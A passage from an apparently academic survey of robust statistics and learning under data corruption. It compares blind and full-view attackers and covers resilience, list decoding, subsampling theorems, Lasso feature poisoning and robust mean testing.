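For a single normal measurement, the median does better, since inserted points that make up 10% of the data move it by at most 0.14. But Bob's bound doesn't require symmetric data, and it doesn't grow with the dimension. The data is standard normal along every direction, so deletion can't move the mean by more than 0.213 in any of them. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, Alice can cause an error of at most 0.43 instead of 10, if the sample is large enough.

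The sample has to be large because a small one may not be resilient even when it is drawn from a resilient distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues show that most of a sample is resilient once its size is around d^1.5/η + d/η², where d is the dimension. Bob can treat the few remaining clean points as if Alice had planted them. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* reduces the dependence on the dimension from d^1.5 to about d log d.

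### From inserting to replacing

A replacement attacker removes clean points as well as adding its own, so the clean data has to withstand more deletion. Suppose the attacker overwrites 100 of 1,000 clean points. The other 900 can play the part of the clean set in the proof above, and Bob's group shares at least 800 points with them. Those 800 are what remains of the original 1,000 after losing 20%, not 11%. Deleting 20% of a standard normal sample moves its mean by at most 0.35, so Bob's error is at most 0.70. (The median's is at most 0.25.)

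*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* proves the corresponding result for distributions. If deleting a share 2η of the clean distribution moves its mean by at most σ, a learner who sees the corrupted distribution can recover the clean mean to within 2σ. The learner picks any distribution that is resilient in this sense and within total variation distance η of the corrupted one. The clean distribution is also within η of the corrupted one, so it is within 2η of the learner's choice. Deleting at most 2η of the probability from each of these two distributions can therefore leave the same distribution, whose mean is within σ of both original means.

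The same paper extends the argument to problems other than estimating the mean, using two conditions on the clean distribution. The best answer for the whole distribution must still do well after a small deletion, and any answer that does well on what remains must also do well on the whole. If the learner finds a nearby distribution that meets both conditions, the best answer for that distribution does well on the part it shares with the clean distribution, and therefore on the clean distribution as a whole.

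The second condition can fail when the task is to predict a number from several features, even if the data fits the true rule exactly. Suppose one feature is zero in 95% of records. An attacker can delete the other 5%, and the remaining records don't show how much that feature affects the number.

The paper also considers an attacker who can move every point, subject to a limit on the average distance. If that limit is 0.1, the attacker can't shift the mean by more than 0.1. But by moving only one in every 10,000 points, each by a distance of 1,000, it can raise the average square of the data by about 100. The proof for this attacker replaces deletion with squeezing values towards a common value. Two distributions within the attacker's limit of each other always have a midpoint that both can reach by squeezing, and the proof uses this midpoint in place of the shared points.

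### Resilient data and fragile algorithms

Resilience is a property of the clean data, not of the algorithm that learns from it, so a single inserted point can ruin the plain average even when the data is resilient. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way to fit a line, has the same weakness. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) proves, under mild conditions, that removing any k of n examples barely changes the fit if k is much smaller than n. This holds even when the number of variables grows in proportion to n. But inserting one sufficiently extreme example can move the line as far as the attacker likes.

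So a proof that an algorithm survives deletions from clean data doesn't protect against insertions, but a deletion test on the data the developer received does. Suppose the developer has 1,000 numbers, and deleting any set of up to 100 would move their average by at most 0.2. If an attacker planted up to 100 of the numbers, deleting those would leave only the clean ones, so the clean average is within 0.2 of the one the developer calculated. An attacker can easily make the data fail this test by planting one huge value. The developer then has to look for a large subset that passes, as Bob does.

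### The cost of the search

Bob's search is impractical if he has to try every group, since there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 900 points out of 1,000. Steinhardt (2018), in *Robust learning*, therefore separates whether an accurate estimate is possible from whether it can be computed quickly. Resilience is enough to make one possible, but the thesis's fast algorithms also need limits on quantities such as the variance.

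Steinhardt and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that works for η up to 1/4 if the clean points have limited variance in every direction. For ordinary distance, it filters out extreme points much as the 2016 algorithm for Gaussian data does. Its error is proportional to √η, as in the last column of the table, but with a larger constant.

Resilient data comes close to meeting this requirement. The same paper proves that if a set is resilient to losing half its points, at least half the points form a core whose variance is limited in every direction, whatever the dimension. Other algorithms rely on a stronger property called stability, which also limits how much deletion can change the variance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the best of these algorithms withstand strong contamination and run in nearly linear time.

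### When most of the data is bad

If Alice controls half the points, she can insert a copy of the clean set, shifted by 1,000. Both halves are equally resilient, so Bob can't tell which is real, but he can narrow the answer down to two candidates.

Steinhardt and colleagues show that a short list is possible even when most points are bad. Suppose Bob has 100,000 points, of which only 10,000 are clean, and the clean ones are standard normal. The most extreme 2.5% of a standard normal sample averages 2.34, so any group of at least 250 clean points has a mean within 2.34 of the true one. Bob can use this as follows:

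1. He picks out separate groups of at least 5,000 points. In each group, every subset with at least 5% of the points must have a mean within 2.34 of the group's centre. He stops when he can't find another such group, so he has at most 20.
2. Fewer than 5,000 clean points are left over, because 5,000 or more would form another group that passes.
3. The groups therefore contain more than 5,000 clean points between them, and in at least one group 5% or more of the points are clean.
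4. That group has at least 250 clean points. Their mean is within 2.34 of both the true mean and the group's centre, so the centre is within 4.7 of the true mean.

Bob's list of 20 centres therefore includes one that is roughly right, though he doesn't know which. In general, if a share α of the data is clean, the list has at most 2/α candidates. A list is useful in its own right when the data comes from several populations, since each can be treated as the clean set.

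An error of 4.7 standard deviations is large, but Bob can reduce it by accepting a longer list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that, for Gaussian data with known variance and any chosen distance r, some list contains a candidate within r of the true mean. The list's length is at most exponential in (log(1/α)/r)², so halving r raises this limit to its fourth power.

### Turning an erasure attack into an insertion attack

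Attackers can also exploit overlap between samples. Suppose two clean samples share 900 points, but the first also contains a set A of 100 points and the second a different set B of 100. An erasure attacker can make the samples identical by deleting A from the first and B from the second. An additive attacker can do so by adding B to the first and A to the second, so that both consist of the 900 shared points, A and B.

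The attacker described earlier who restores the missing tail of a normal distribution works this way. It can be blind because the missing tail is always the same.

Lechner and colleagues extend the idea to cases where the missing piece depends on the sample. They start from an erasure attack that makes samples from two sources look alike. A full-view attacker who wants the same confusion by adding points takes three steps:

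1. Work out which points the erasure attack would delete from the clean sample, and which would remain.
2. Suppose that the remaining points had come from the other source, and draw at random a set of points that the erasure attack could have deleted from such a sample.
3. Add those points to the clean sample.

The enlarged samples from the two sources are at least as hard to tell apart as the erased ones. The attacker's budget is also the same when counted as a share of the clean sample. If the sources are far apart, no answer is close to both, so every learner fails on at least one of them about half the time.

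In the second step, the attacker needs to see the data. In the last section's class with rare identifying points, about 300 of the learner's draws are numbers from either a set of a trillion or an unknown half of that set. If the full set is the true one, the attacker adds identifying points for some half that contains all the numbers drawn. If a half is the true one, the attacker adds identifying points for the full set. Either way, the learner sees about 300 numbers, identifying points for the full set, and identifying points for a half that contains all the numbers drawn.

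A blind attacker has to choose the half before the sample is drawn, so the chance that the half contains all 300 numbers is about one in 10⁹⁰. Normally, about 150 of the numbers will fall outside it, which shows the learner that the identifying points are fake.

So far, the attacker has had to know which source is the true one. Lechner and colleagues also construct a single attacker that doesn't need to know this but uses twice the budget. Call the points that the erasure attack would remove an A-piece if they come from one source and a B-piece if they come from the other. The clean sample contains one piece. The attacker adds two A-pieces, two B-pieces, or one of each, with equal probability.

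The sample now has one, two or three A-pieces if it came from the A source, and none, one or two if it came from the B source. The learner can identify the source from this count only if it is three or zero, which happens a third of the time. Adding nine pieces instead of two would reduce this to a tenth of the time but take nine times the original budget.

### Which attackers a learnable class survives

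These results complete a table showing whether every class of distributions that is learnable from clean data stays learnable under attack.

| Attacker | Erasing points | Adding points |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | Yes |
| Full-view | No | No |

Ben-David and colleagues proved a negative result for erasure and a positive one for insertion, both against blind attackers, and asked whether the positive result extends to full-view attackers. The negative result does extend, because a full-view attacker can imitate a blind one. Lechner and colleagues settled the question for full-view insertion by inverting the erasure attack.

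The table shows that learnability under blind additions does not generally imply learnability under full-view additions. The earlier example of an algorithm that counts heads showed only that one badly chosen algorithm can lose its guarantee, but here every algorithm fails, however much data it has.

When the attacker is blind, erasure is the main obstacle to learning, since a class that survives erasure also survives replacement, though with a larger constant. If the constant for erasure is α, Ben-David and colleagues give a constant of 2α + 4 for replacement, so an α of 2 would become 8.

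The full-view answers stay the same even if the permitted error is larger than a fixed multiple of η, such as one proportional to √η. Lechner and colleagues show that for any error bound that shrinks continuously to zero with η, there is a learnable class for which no learner can meet the bound against either full-view attacker. They leave open whether there is a single class for which no such bound can be met.

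A "no" in the table means only that some class fails. Normal distributions with known variance, for example, stay learnable under all four attackers. Lechner and colleagues' counterexample also works only when the number of possible data points is unlimited, so it doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant's result on subsampling.

The differences in the table disappear when the learner only has to decide between two known distributions. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, whether the attacker adds, erases or replaces points, withstanding a full-view attacker at rate η takes no more samples, up to constant factors, than withstanding a blind one at a slightly higher rate. Combined with their comparison of the three kinds of change, this result makes all six attackers equivalent for this problem once their rates are adjusted by a factor of at most about 2.

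## Turning protection against a blind attacker into protection against a full-view one

Most learning tasks are harder than deciding between two known distributions. In 2022, Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked a question that covers all of them. Suppose an algorithm succeeds against every blind attacker who makes a certain kind of change at a certain rate. Is there always a modified algorithm that does about as well against a full-view attacker who makes the same kind of change at the same rate?

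The question has to allow for modifying the algorithm, because some algorithms fail without modification. One example is the earlier algorithm that checks whether the number of heads in 10,000 tosses is divisible by 100.

### Training on a random part of a larger dataset

Blanc, Lange and colleagues proposed modifying the algorithm by subsampling. A developer whose algorithm needs n points collects a larger number, m. The full-view attacker sees all m points and corrupts its usual share of them. The developer then draws n of the m points at random and runs the original algorithm on those alone. The attacker knows this procedure but can't predict which points the developer will draw.

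Subsampling fixes the head-counting algorithm. Suppose the developer collects a million tosses, the attacker may change 10,000 of them, and the algorithm counts heads only in a random sample of 10,000. The attacker can easily make the total number of heads a multiple of 100, but the number in the sample varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 50. Whatever the attacker does, the sample count is divisible by 100 about 1% of the time, the same as against a blind attacker.

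In effect, the m collected points take the place of the distribution. The attacker corrupts them first, and the learner then draws its n training points from them, which is the order of events for a blind attacker. The full-view attacker can still exploit accidental differences between the m points and the true distribution. If m is far larger than the number of possible data points, each possible value appears at close to its true frequency and there is little to exploit, but this would usually take an impractical amount of data. Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that a much smaller m is enough, growing only polynomially with n and with the logarithm of the number of possible data points. They proved this for attackers who add points, and found that one broad class of algorithms doesn't need subsampling at all.

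### Algorithms that use only averages

That class is the statistical query algorithms, which receive only approximate averages of the data. The head-counting algorithm isn't one of them, because the approximate share of heads doesn't determine whether the number of heads is divisible by 100.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that, for statistical query algorithms, a full-view attacker is no more dangerous than a blind one if the sample is large enough and the developer rounds each average before giving it to the algorithm. With high probability, some blind attack could then have produced the same answers the algorithm receives.

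The reason is easiest to see with a single question, such as what share of a coin's tosses are heads. At η = 0.01, a blind attacker can raise the share from 0.50 to 0.51. A full-view attacker can add 0.01 to the clean sample's share, which is close to 0.50 in a large sample, so the result is again about 0.51.

The general proof for one question has two steps. First, if the full-view attacker corrupts a clean sample, a point picked at random from the result follows a distribution that a blind attacker could have chosen. The highest average the full-view attacker can reach is therefore, in expectation over clean samples, no higher than the blind attacker's best. Second, changing one clean point barely changes that highest average, so it is rarely far from its typical value.

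When an algorithm asks several questions, a full-view attacker might aim for a combination of answers that no blind attack could produce. Blanc, Lange and colleagues show that any such combination would also push a single weighted average of the questions above the blind attacker's limit, which the argument for one question rules out. For an algorithm that asks ten questions and needs every answer to be within 0.01 with 99% probability, the constants in their proof give a requirement of about 4.6 million points when the attacker can replace points.

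The result for statistical query algorithms covers a lot of existing work. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial corruption that couldn't be written as a statistical query algorithm. But Blanc and Valiant point out that some tasks have fast algorithms and no fast statistical query algorithm. Even when a statistical query version exists, the developer has to find it, and the number of points it needs may not be simply related to the number the original needed.

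### Attackers who can only add points

Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that subsampling works for every algorithm against additive attackers. Their proof relies on the fact that, although a full-view additive attacker sees the clean sample before choosing what to plant, the sets of points it can choose from are the same for every sample.

For any one planted set fixed in advance, the probability of drawing a clean sample on which it does noticeably better than a blind attack shrinks exponentially as m grows. But the number of sets the attacker could plant also grows exponentially with m, so for almost every sample there might still be some set that does well.

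The proof gets around this by replacing each planted set with a coarse copy. The copy consists of n²/ε points drawn at random from the planted set, each repeated until the copy is as large as the original. Here ε is the error the developer will tolerate. The learner sees only n points, so the replacement makes no difference unless the learner draws two copies of the same point. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the copy is built from 100,000 points, and the chance of a repeat is below 5%. The number of possible coarse copies doesn't grow with m, so with enough data it is unlikely that any of them does noticeably better than a blind attack. For a fixed ε, an m of order n⁴ times the logarithm of the number of possible data points is enough.

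This result applies to the earlier example of an algorithm that searches patient records for the features that affect a disease. Deng and colleagues showed that a full-view attacker could often make such an algorithm select the wrong features in settings where a blind attacker would fail. According to Blanc, Lange and colleagues, the same algorithm would select the right features if it first subsampled from a larger dataset.

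The argument fails for erasure because a short list of instructions can't represent everything the attacker might do. There are about 2ᵐ ways to erase half of m points, and an instruction such as "erase the 7th and the 12th" is harmful only if those points happen to matter. An attacker that had to pick from a short list written before the sample existed would therefore lose most of its power.

### If any modification works, subsampling does

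Blanc, Lange and colleagues couldn't prove their conjecture for every kind of change, but they showed that subsampling works if any modification does. If some modified algorithm needs m points to perform as well against full-view attackers as the original does against blind ones, then subsampling from about m² points also works, up to factors that depend on ε.

In the proof, the collected points take the place of the distribution. If the modified algorithm exists, we can tell how well the best blind attacker does against the original algorithm from the modified algorithm's behavior on a modest number of clean samples of size m. That success rate can therefore depend only on features of the distribution that show up in about m points. If we collect far more than m² points and draw m of them at random, repeats are rare, so the draws look just like fresh ones from the true distribution. The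 best blind attacker must then do about as well when the collected points replace the distribution, and its success rate in that case is the full-view attacker's success rate against subsampling.

The hypothetical modified algorithm could take any amount of computing time, even infinite. The subsampled algorithm is still about as fast as the original, apart from collecting and sampling the data.

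### The general theorem

Blanc and Valiant proved the conjecture for every kind of change that their cost functions can describe, including erasing, replacing and relabelling. Let Δ be the degree of the cost function, which is the largest number of values that any one point can take. The theorem can be put as follows:

Let A be any algorithm that takes n points, and let A′ run A on a random n out of m points, drawn without replacement. If m is at least a constant times

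n⁴(ln Δ)²/ε⁴,

then for every clean distribution and every set of possible outputs, the highest probability of an output in that set is the same, to within ε, for A against blind attackers and for A′ against full-view attackers.

The theorem applies when the set of outputs is the set of wrong answers, so it carries over any guarantee about how often an algorithm fails. For example, suppose A estimates a mean to within 0.1 with probability at least 95% against every blind attacker. With ε = 0.01, A′ then achieves the same accuracy with probability at least 94% against every full-view attacker.

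The theorem also holds in the other direction. If a blind attacker can make A fail 30% of the time, some full-view attacker can make A′ fail at least 29% of the time, so subsampling adds no protection that A lacked. This follows from the earlier argument, in which a full-view attacker imitates a blind one and undoes a few changes when it goes over budget. This direction needs only 25n²/ε² points, or 25 million when n = 100 and ε = 0.1.

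Two attackers with partial knowledge, malicious noise and the fixed batch of planted points, are both at least as strong as Huber's attacker and no stronger than full-view addition, up to small errors that the theorem allows for. Blanc and Valiant conclude that subsampling makes all four equivalent.

### Why one blind attacker is not enough

The hard half of the proof must show that a full-view attacker gains almost nothing over blind ones when the learner subsamples. Blanc and Valiant use a fair coin to show that the proof cannot work by finding, for each full-view attacker, a single blind attacker who gives the learner nearly the same data.

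Suppose the developer collects 1,000 tosses, the attacker may change half of them, and the learner then draws two. The full-view attacker looks at the sample and flips every toss that shows the less common face, choosing a face at random if there is a tie. This takes at most 500 changes and leaves either all heads or all tails, with equal probability, so the learner's two tosses always match.

A blind attacker can set the probability of heads to anything from 0 to 1, but its tosses are independent. At one half, the two tosses differ half the time, and at 1 they always match but the learner never sees tails. The best compromise is about 0.71, which still leaves a total variation distance of about 0.41 from the full-view attacker's data. Collecting more than 1,000 tosses doesn't reduce this distance, because the full-view attacker can use the same strategy on a sample of any size.

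However, a blind attacker can match this data exactly. Before the developer collects anything, the attacker tosses a private coin to decide whether to make every toss in the data heads or every toss tails. This strategy is a random mixture of two blind attacks.

To prove the theorem, it is enough to show that some mixture of blind attacks produces nearly the same data as the full-view attack. Suppose the full-view attacker makes the subsampled learner fail with probability q, and the mixture matches the resulting data to within ε. Then the original learner fails with probability at least q − ε on average over the attacks in the mixture. At least one of these attacks does at least as well as the average, so if no blind attack makes the original learner fail with probability above δ, then q is at most δ + ε.

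The learner determines which attack in the mixture does the damage. A learner that fails when it sees two heads is vulnerable to the all-heads attack, and one that fails when it sees two tails is vulnerable to the other attack.

### Splitting a full-view attack into blind ones

To build the mixture for an arbitrary full-view attacker, Blanc and Valiant sort the corrupted samples it might produce into cases and match each case with a blind attack. This works if, in a typical case, the n points that the learner draws are nearly independent, as they would be under a blind attack, and each approximately follows a distribution that the blind attacker's budget allows.

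Either condition is easy to meet alone. If every possible corrupted sample is a separate case, the learner draws from a fixed list of m points, and its draws are almost independent when m is much larger than n². But a blind attacker may be unable to produce such a list. For instance, if the clean distribution is spread evenly over far more than m values, an attacker who replaces half the probability can't concentrate the whole distribution on only m values.

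At the other extreme, all the corrupted samples can form a single case. A randomly chosen point then follows a distribution that the budget allows, because the full-view attacker's average cost is always within budget. In the coin example, this is the distribution of a fair coin toss. But several points may depend on each other, as the two matching tosses do.

Blanc and Valiant solve this by picking k points of the corrupted sample at random and treating each possible set of values as a separate case. In the coin example, k = 1 is enough because one toss reveals whether the attacker chose all heads or all tails. The other tosses are then fixed, so they are trivially independent.

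For other attacks, the proof uses the pinning lemma, which statistical physicists and computer scientists discovered independently. The lemma says that fixing the values of a fairly small random set of variables makes most small groups of the remaining variables nearly independent. The usual version would make k depend on how many values a data point can have, but Blanc and Valiant strengthened it so that only Δ matters.

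Their version measures dependence by mutual information, which is how much we learn about one quantity from knowing another. The clean points are independent, so any dependence between corrupted points must come from the attacker's choices. The attacker chooses each point from at most Δ values, so each choice carries at most ln Δ of information. This limits how much we can learn about a typical corrupted point from all the others.

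Revealing points one at a time uses up this limited supply. While the unrevealed points still depend strongly on each other, each new value tells us a good deal about the rest, and that can't continue for long. So for any limit K, there is some k no greater than K at which n of the remaining points are close to independent. On average over the cases, their total variation distance from independent points is at most

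n√(ln Δ/(2K)).

Fixing k points also reveals information about the clean sample, so within each case the clean points no longer follow D exactly. Here too the information has to come from the attacker's choices, because the clean versions of the k points carry no information about the other clean points. The k choices carry at most k ln Δ of information, spread over about m clean points, so on average the distribution of a random clean point moves by at most about √(k ln Δ/(2m)). A blind attacker who applies the same changes to D itself gets a distribution that is just as close to the full-view attacker's, and over n draws the error grows by a factor of at most n.

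Leaving out some much smaller terms, the total error is therefore at most

n√(ln Δ/(2K)) + n√(K ln Δ/(2m)).

A larger K shrinks the first term and increases the second. To keep the first at ε/2, K has to be 2n² ln Δ/ε². Keeping the second at ε/2 then requires

m = 2n²K ln Δ/ε² = 4n⁴(ln Δ)²/ε⁴.

The fourth powers arise because the proof introduces a factor of n²/ε² twice, once to make the points independent and once to keep the blind attacks within budget.

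### What it costs

Suppose a spam filter trains on 100 emails and withstands a blind attacker who changes labels. Each email has two possible labels, so Δ = 2. To protect the filter from a full-view attacker with ε = 0.1, the theorem asks for

100⁴ × (ln 2)²/0.1⁴ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹¹

emails before constants, or about 500 billion. With the constants from the proof it is about 1.9 trillion. The filter still trains on only 100 of them.

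Doubling n or halving ε multiplies the requirement by 16. These are the figures for other kinds of change, again with n = 100, ε = 0.1 and no constants:

| What the attacker can do | Δ | Points to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Change a label, two labels | 2 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Change a label, ten labels | 10 | 5 × 10¹² |
| Replace a 32-bit number | 2³² | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Replace a CIFAR-10 photograph | 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

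Erasure also has Δ = 2, but an erased point leaves an empty slot and the algorithm still needs n real points, so Blanc and Valiant draw at least 2n/(1 − η) slots instead of n. With n = 100 and η = 0.05, that is 211 slots, which raises the requirement about twentyfold.

For a dataset of realistic size, the formula guarantees little. With a million examples, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, it covers only algorithms that train on three points.

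These numbers are upper limits for the worst possible algorithm, and many algorithms need far less. For the head-counting algorithm with n = 10,000, the theorem requires about 5 × 10¹⁹ tosses at ε = 0.1, although a million were enough. Some increase is unavoidable in general, because certain tasks need about n² points against a full-view attacker when n are enough against a blind one, but nobody has shown that any task needs n⁴.

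The error ε adds to the original failure probability, so protecting a very reliable algorithm while keeping it that reliable takes far more data. If the spam filter fails against blind attackers once in a million times, keeping its failure rate near that level means setting ε to about one in a million. The number of emails required then rises to about 5 × 10³¹.

### When the number of possible values matters

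The requirement for erasure is the same whether the data consists of coin tosses or photographs. A photograph can hold thousands of bits, but those bits are drawn independently for each example. The attacker decides only whether to erase each photograph, and only these decisions can create dependence between examples.

A replacement attacker can write anything into a photograph, including thousands of bits of information about the rest of the sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues constructed an algorithm for which subsampling fails against an attacker that only adds points, unless m grows with the length of the data points.

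Each data point in the example is a long string of plus and minus signs, and clean strings are completely random. The algorithm outputs "yes" if every string in its sample agrees with some other string in the sample in noticeably more than half of its positions. A blind attacker can't force a "yes". Its planted strings may resemble each other, but the sample almost certainly contains a clean string, which is unlikely to resemble any string chosen independently of it.

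The full-view attacker divides the clean strings into groups. For each group, it plants a new string that has the group's majority sign in each place. With 10,000 places, two random strings agree in about 5,000, give or take 50. The majority string for a group of 25 agrees with each member in about 5,800 places, so every clean string now has a planted string that matches it much more closely than a random string would.

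Subsampling separates most strings from their relatives. The attacker therefore has to use larger groups, and put each string in many of them, so that each string in the learner's small sample still has a relative there. The majority string of a larger group resembles each member less closely, but even a slight resemblance can be distinguished from chance if the strings are long enough. This means the attack still works when m is as large as n times the length of the strings, up to logarithmic factors. The length of a string is the logarithm of the number of possible strings, so m must grow at least in proportion to this logarithm to defeat the attack.

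No other modification can avoid this dependence entirely. If another modification worked with m points, subsampling would work with about m², so m must grow at least as fast as the square root of the strings' length. Blanc and Valiant extended the example to every kind of change that lets some point take many values at limited cost, provided the attacker can't change all the data.

If the number of possible data points is infinite, the theorem gives no finite m for adding or replacing. This is how a class of distributions can be learnable under blind additions but not under full-view ones, as in the counterexample by Lechner and colleagues. But for erasure, Δ is 2 even then, so any class that is learnable under blind erasure is also learnable under full-view erasure.

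Measurements such as heights and temperatures can in principle take infinitely many values, but a computer stores them with limited precision. If an algorithm reads b bits of each of d coordinates, the number of possible data points, Δ, is effectively 2ᵇᵈ, and ln Δ is about 0.69bd. For a polynomial-time algorithm, ln Δ is normally polynomial in n, so the subsampled version needs only polynomially more data.

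### What does not carry over

The theorem does not protect the original algorithm on its original data. A full-view attacker can still defeat the head-counting algorithm when the algorithm uses all 10,000 tosses. A developer who can't collect more data can subsample the existing data, but the algorithm then has fewer points to work with. Its guarantee against blind attackers must hold at that smaller size.

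Subsampling doesn't change the corruption rate either. If the attacker controls 5% of the large dataset, it controls about 5% of the points the learner draws, so subsampling doesn't help an algorithm that withstands only 3% corruption from a blind attacker.

The original guarantee must also cover the right kind of blind attacker, which for erasure is one who deletes by rule rather than by listing positions.

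The theorem also does not turn protection against one kind of change into protection against another. With subsampling, an algorithm that withstands blind additions also withstands full-view additions, but an attacker who erases or replaces points may still defeat it. For Gaussian means in many dimensions, the known obstacle to fast and accurate estimation under replacement exists even when the attacker is blind, so a developer needs a better algorithm for replacement before subsampling can help.

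## What seeing the data is worth to an attacker

Subsampling can protect an algorithm from attackers who see the data, but the developer has to collect more data. How much more depends on what the attacker learns from the sample. In some tasks it learns almost nothing useful, while in others it finds a weak point that it could not have predicted from the distribution.

### One fragile feature among 500,000

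Deng and colleagues' patient-records example has such a weak point. The attacker might be a drug company that wants the algorithm to select an irrelevant feature to help sell a medicine.

The algorithm is the Lasso, a form of linear regression that chooses its coefficients to minimise

Σ (prediction error)² + 2λ × Σ |coefficient|.

The Lasso penalizes large coefficients, and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero, and the Lasso selects the features with nonzero coefficients. A feature's score is the sum, over all records, of the feature's value times the prediction error. The Lasso does not select a feature as long as its score is between −λ and λ.

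Irrelevant features have scores of zero on average, but if there are enough of them, one will have a score close to the limit by chance. A full-view attacker can find this feature and push its score over the limit by planting records in which that feature is 1, every other feature is 0, and the outcome is 1 (or −1 if the score is negative). Each record moves the score by 1.

Deng and colleagues' synthetic data has 300 records and 500,000 features. If the noise in the outcomes has a standard deviation of 1, their formula for λ gives about 125. The scores of irrelevant features then have a standard deviation of about 17, and the most extreme score is typically about 84. By this rough calculation, a full-view attacker needs about 42 planted records, while an attacker who picks a feature at random needs about 125 on average. With 50 records each, the full-view attacker succeeds more than 99%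 of the time, and the random-pick attacker succeeds about once in 150,000 tries.

Knowing the distribution doesn't help the blind attacker, because every irrelevant feature has the same distribution and is equally likely to be the fragile one. The attacker also can't target all of them at once, because the game limits the total size of the values in a planted record.

Deng and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily wide. For any budget and any two probabilities between 0 and 1, there is a problem of this kind in which every blind attacker succeeds with at most the lower probability and some full-view attacker succeeds with at least the higher one. Adding irrelevant features widens the gap because it gives the full-view attacker more chances to find a fragile feature.

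More records make the Lasso safer against a fixed number of planted ones. Both λ and the most extreme score grow with the square root of the number of records, so going from 300 records to 30,000 raises the number the full-view attacker must plant from 42 to about 420. As a share of the data, however, that is a drop from 14% to 1.4%, so the attack gets easier as the dataset grows if the attacker controls a fixed share of it.

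### Attackers who see part of the data

The attackers in the experiments saw between 0% and 100% of the records. They all planted the same kind of record, so their attacks differed only in which feature they chose as the most fragile. Deng and colleagues counted how many planted records it took to get that feature selected, averaged over 30 random choices of the visible records. On the synthetic data, the attacker who saw no records needed to plant far more than the one who saw them all.

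They also used five real datasets: three of gene measurements, one of Boston house prices, and the MNIST digits, with each pixel as a feature. They set λ so that the Lasso selected at least ten features from the clean data.

Two of the gene datasets, one with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes and the other with 171 patients and 5,748 genes, gave results much like those from the synthetic data. Even an attacker who saw half the records could not identify the most fragile feature. A feature that happens to match the noise in one half of a small, noisy dataset often doesn't match it in the other. In some experiments, seeing 20% of the data was hardly better than seeing none. MNIST is less noisy, and there the number of records the attacker had to plant fell faster as it saw more of the data.

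### Hiding the sample or hiding the rule

Deng and colleagues describe a second gap, for a classifier, but it depends on hiding more than the sample from the attacker. The data points lie in a plane, and a line through the origin separates the two labels. The learner picks the line that makes the fewest errors on its training data.

Suppose the attacker can add one point for every ten clean points. A full-view attacker works out the line from the clean points and rotates it until it misclassifies slightly less than 10% of them. It then plants its points between the two lines, close to the rotated one, and labels them as the rotated line would. The original line gets every planted point wrong, which is more errors than the rotated line makes on the clean points. The learner therefore picks the rotated line and misclassifies nearly 10% of new points.

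The paper proves that a blind attacker can raise the average error only by an amount proportional to η², or about 2% here, but this attacker also doesn't know the true line. An attacker who knew the line but saw no data could plant almost the same points as one who saw the data, and would do almost as much damage. The Lasso result is stronger evidence that hiding the sample helps, because there the blind attacker knows the distribution and still fails.

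### Detecting a shift in a mean

The Lasso gap concerns one algorithm, but Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a basic statistical test that no algorithm can remove. Each data point has d independent normal coordinates with standard deviation 1. The learner must decide whether the mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero in an unknown direction.

On clean data, the learner can add up all the points and check whether the sum is longer than expected by chance. This test takes about √d/α² points, while estimating the mean to within α takes about d/α². With d = 10,000 and α = 0.01, that is a million points for the test and 100 million for the estimate, ignoring constants.

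The blind attacker in this work is the one who prepares a fixed batch of points in advance. If η is somewhat smaller than α, the numbers of points needed for the test, up to logarithmic factors, are

blind: max(√d/α², dη³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dη/α²))

full-view: max(√d/α², dη²/α⁴).

The full-view formula comes from earlier work by Narayanan, and the blind one is new. For d = 10,000 and α = 0.01, they give:

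| Corruption rate η | Points needed, blind attacker | Points needed, full-view attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.003 | 1 million | 9 million |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 100 million |

The last row is at the edge of the range where the formulas apply. It is an example of the case Blanc and Valiant cite, in which n points are enough against a blind attacker but a full-view attacker raises the requirement to about n^(4/3). At that rate, testing under a full-view attack takes as much data as estimating the mean.

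The blind attacker doesn't raise the number of points required in this table, but it can in higher dimensions. With d = 100 million and both α and η at 0.01, the requirement is 100 million points for clean data, 10 billion with a blind attacker, and a trillion with a full-view attacker.

Canonne and colleagues found that the full-view requirement is the same when the attacker can only add points, so the gap doesn't come from the ability to remove clean points.

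### Why the direction matters

Suppose d is 10,000, the true mean is zero, and the learner has 10 million points. The sum of the clean points has a length of about 316,000, so its squared length is about 100 billion. A real shift of 0.01 in the mean would add about 10 billion to the squared length.

A full-view attacker with η = 0.01 can fake this shift. It calculates the sum of the clean points, then plants 100,000 points that look ordinary except for an extra 0.16 each in the direction of that sum. Clean points vary by 1 in every direction, so the extra 0.16 is hard to notice.

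A blind attacker must choose its direction in advance. In 10,000 dimensions, that direction will be almost perpendicular to the clean sum, so the clean sum extends only about 3,200 along it instead of 316,000. The same attack then has only a few percent of the effect.

The blind attacker could push its points much further in one direction, so that their sum alone is long enough to make the test give the wrong answer. But their sum would then be much longer than that of a clean group of the same size, and the learner can search for groups with unusually long sums. The attacker could also try to hide a real shift by planting points on the opposite side. These points increase the variance in the direction of the total sum, so the new test also checks that variance.

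The learner can lose this advantage when it cleans the data. Standard methods examine the whole dataset and discard suspicious points, including some clean ones, so the clean points that survive are no longer independent of what the attacker planted. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data at random into two parts. They use the first part to choose a few directions and discard points in the second part that lie far out in those directions. The cutoff is loose enough that it almost never removes a clean point.

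### Fast algorithms may not benefit

Searching for suspicious groups takes exponential time. Canonne and colleagues also give a fast test, whose running time grows with the square of the input size. Given about as many points as the full-view formula requires, the fast test withstands a full-view attacker. They know of no fast test that needs fewer points when the attacker is blind.

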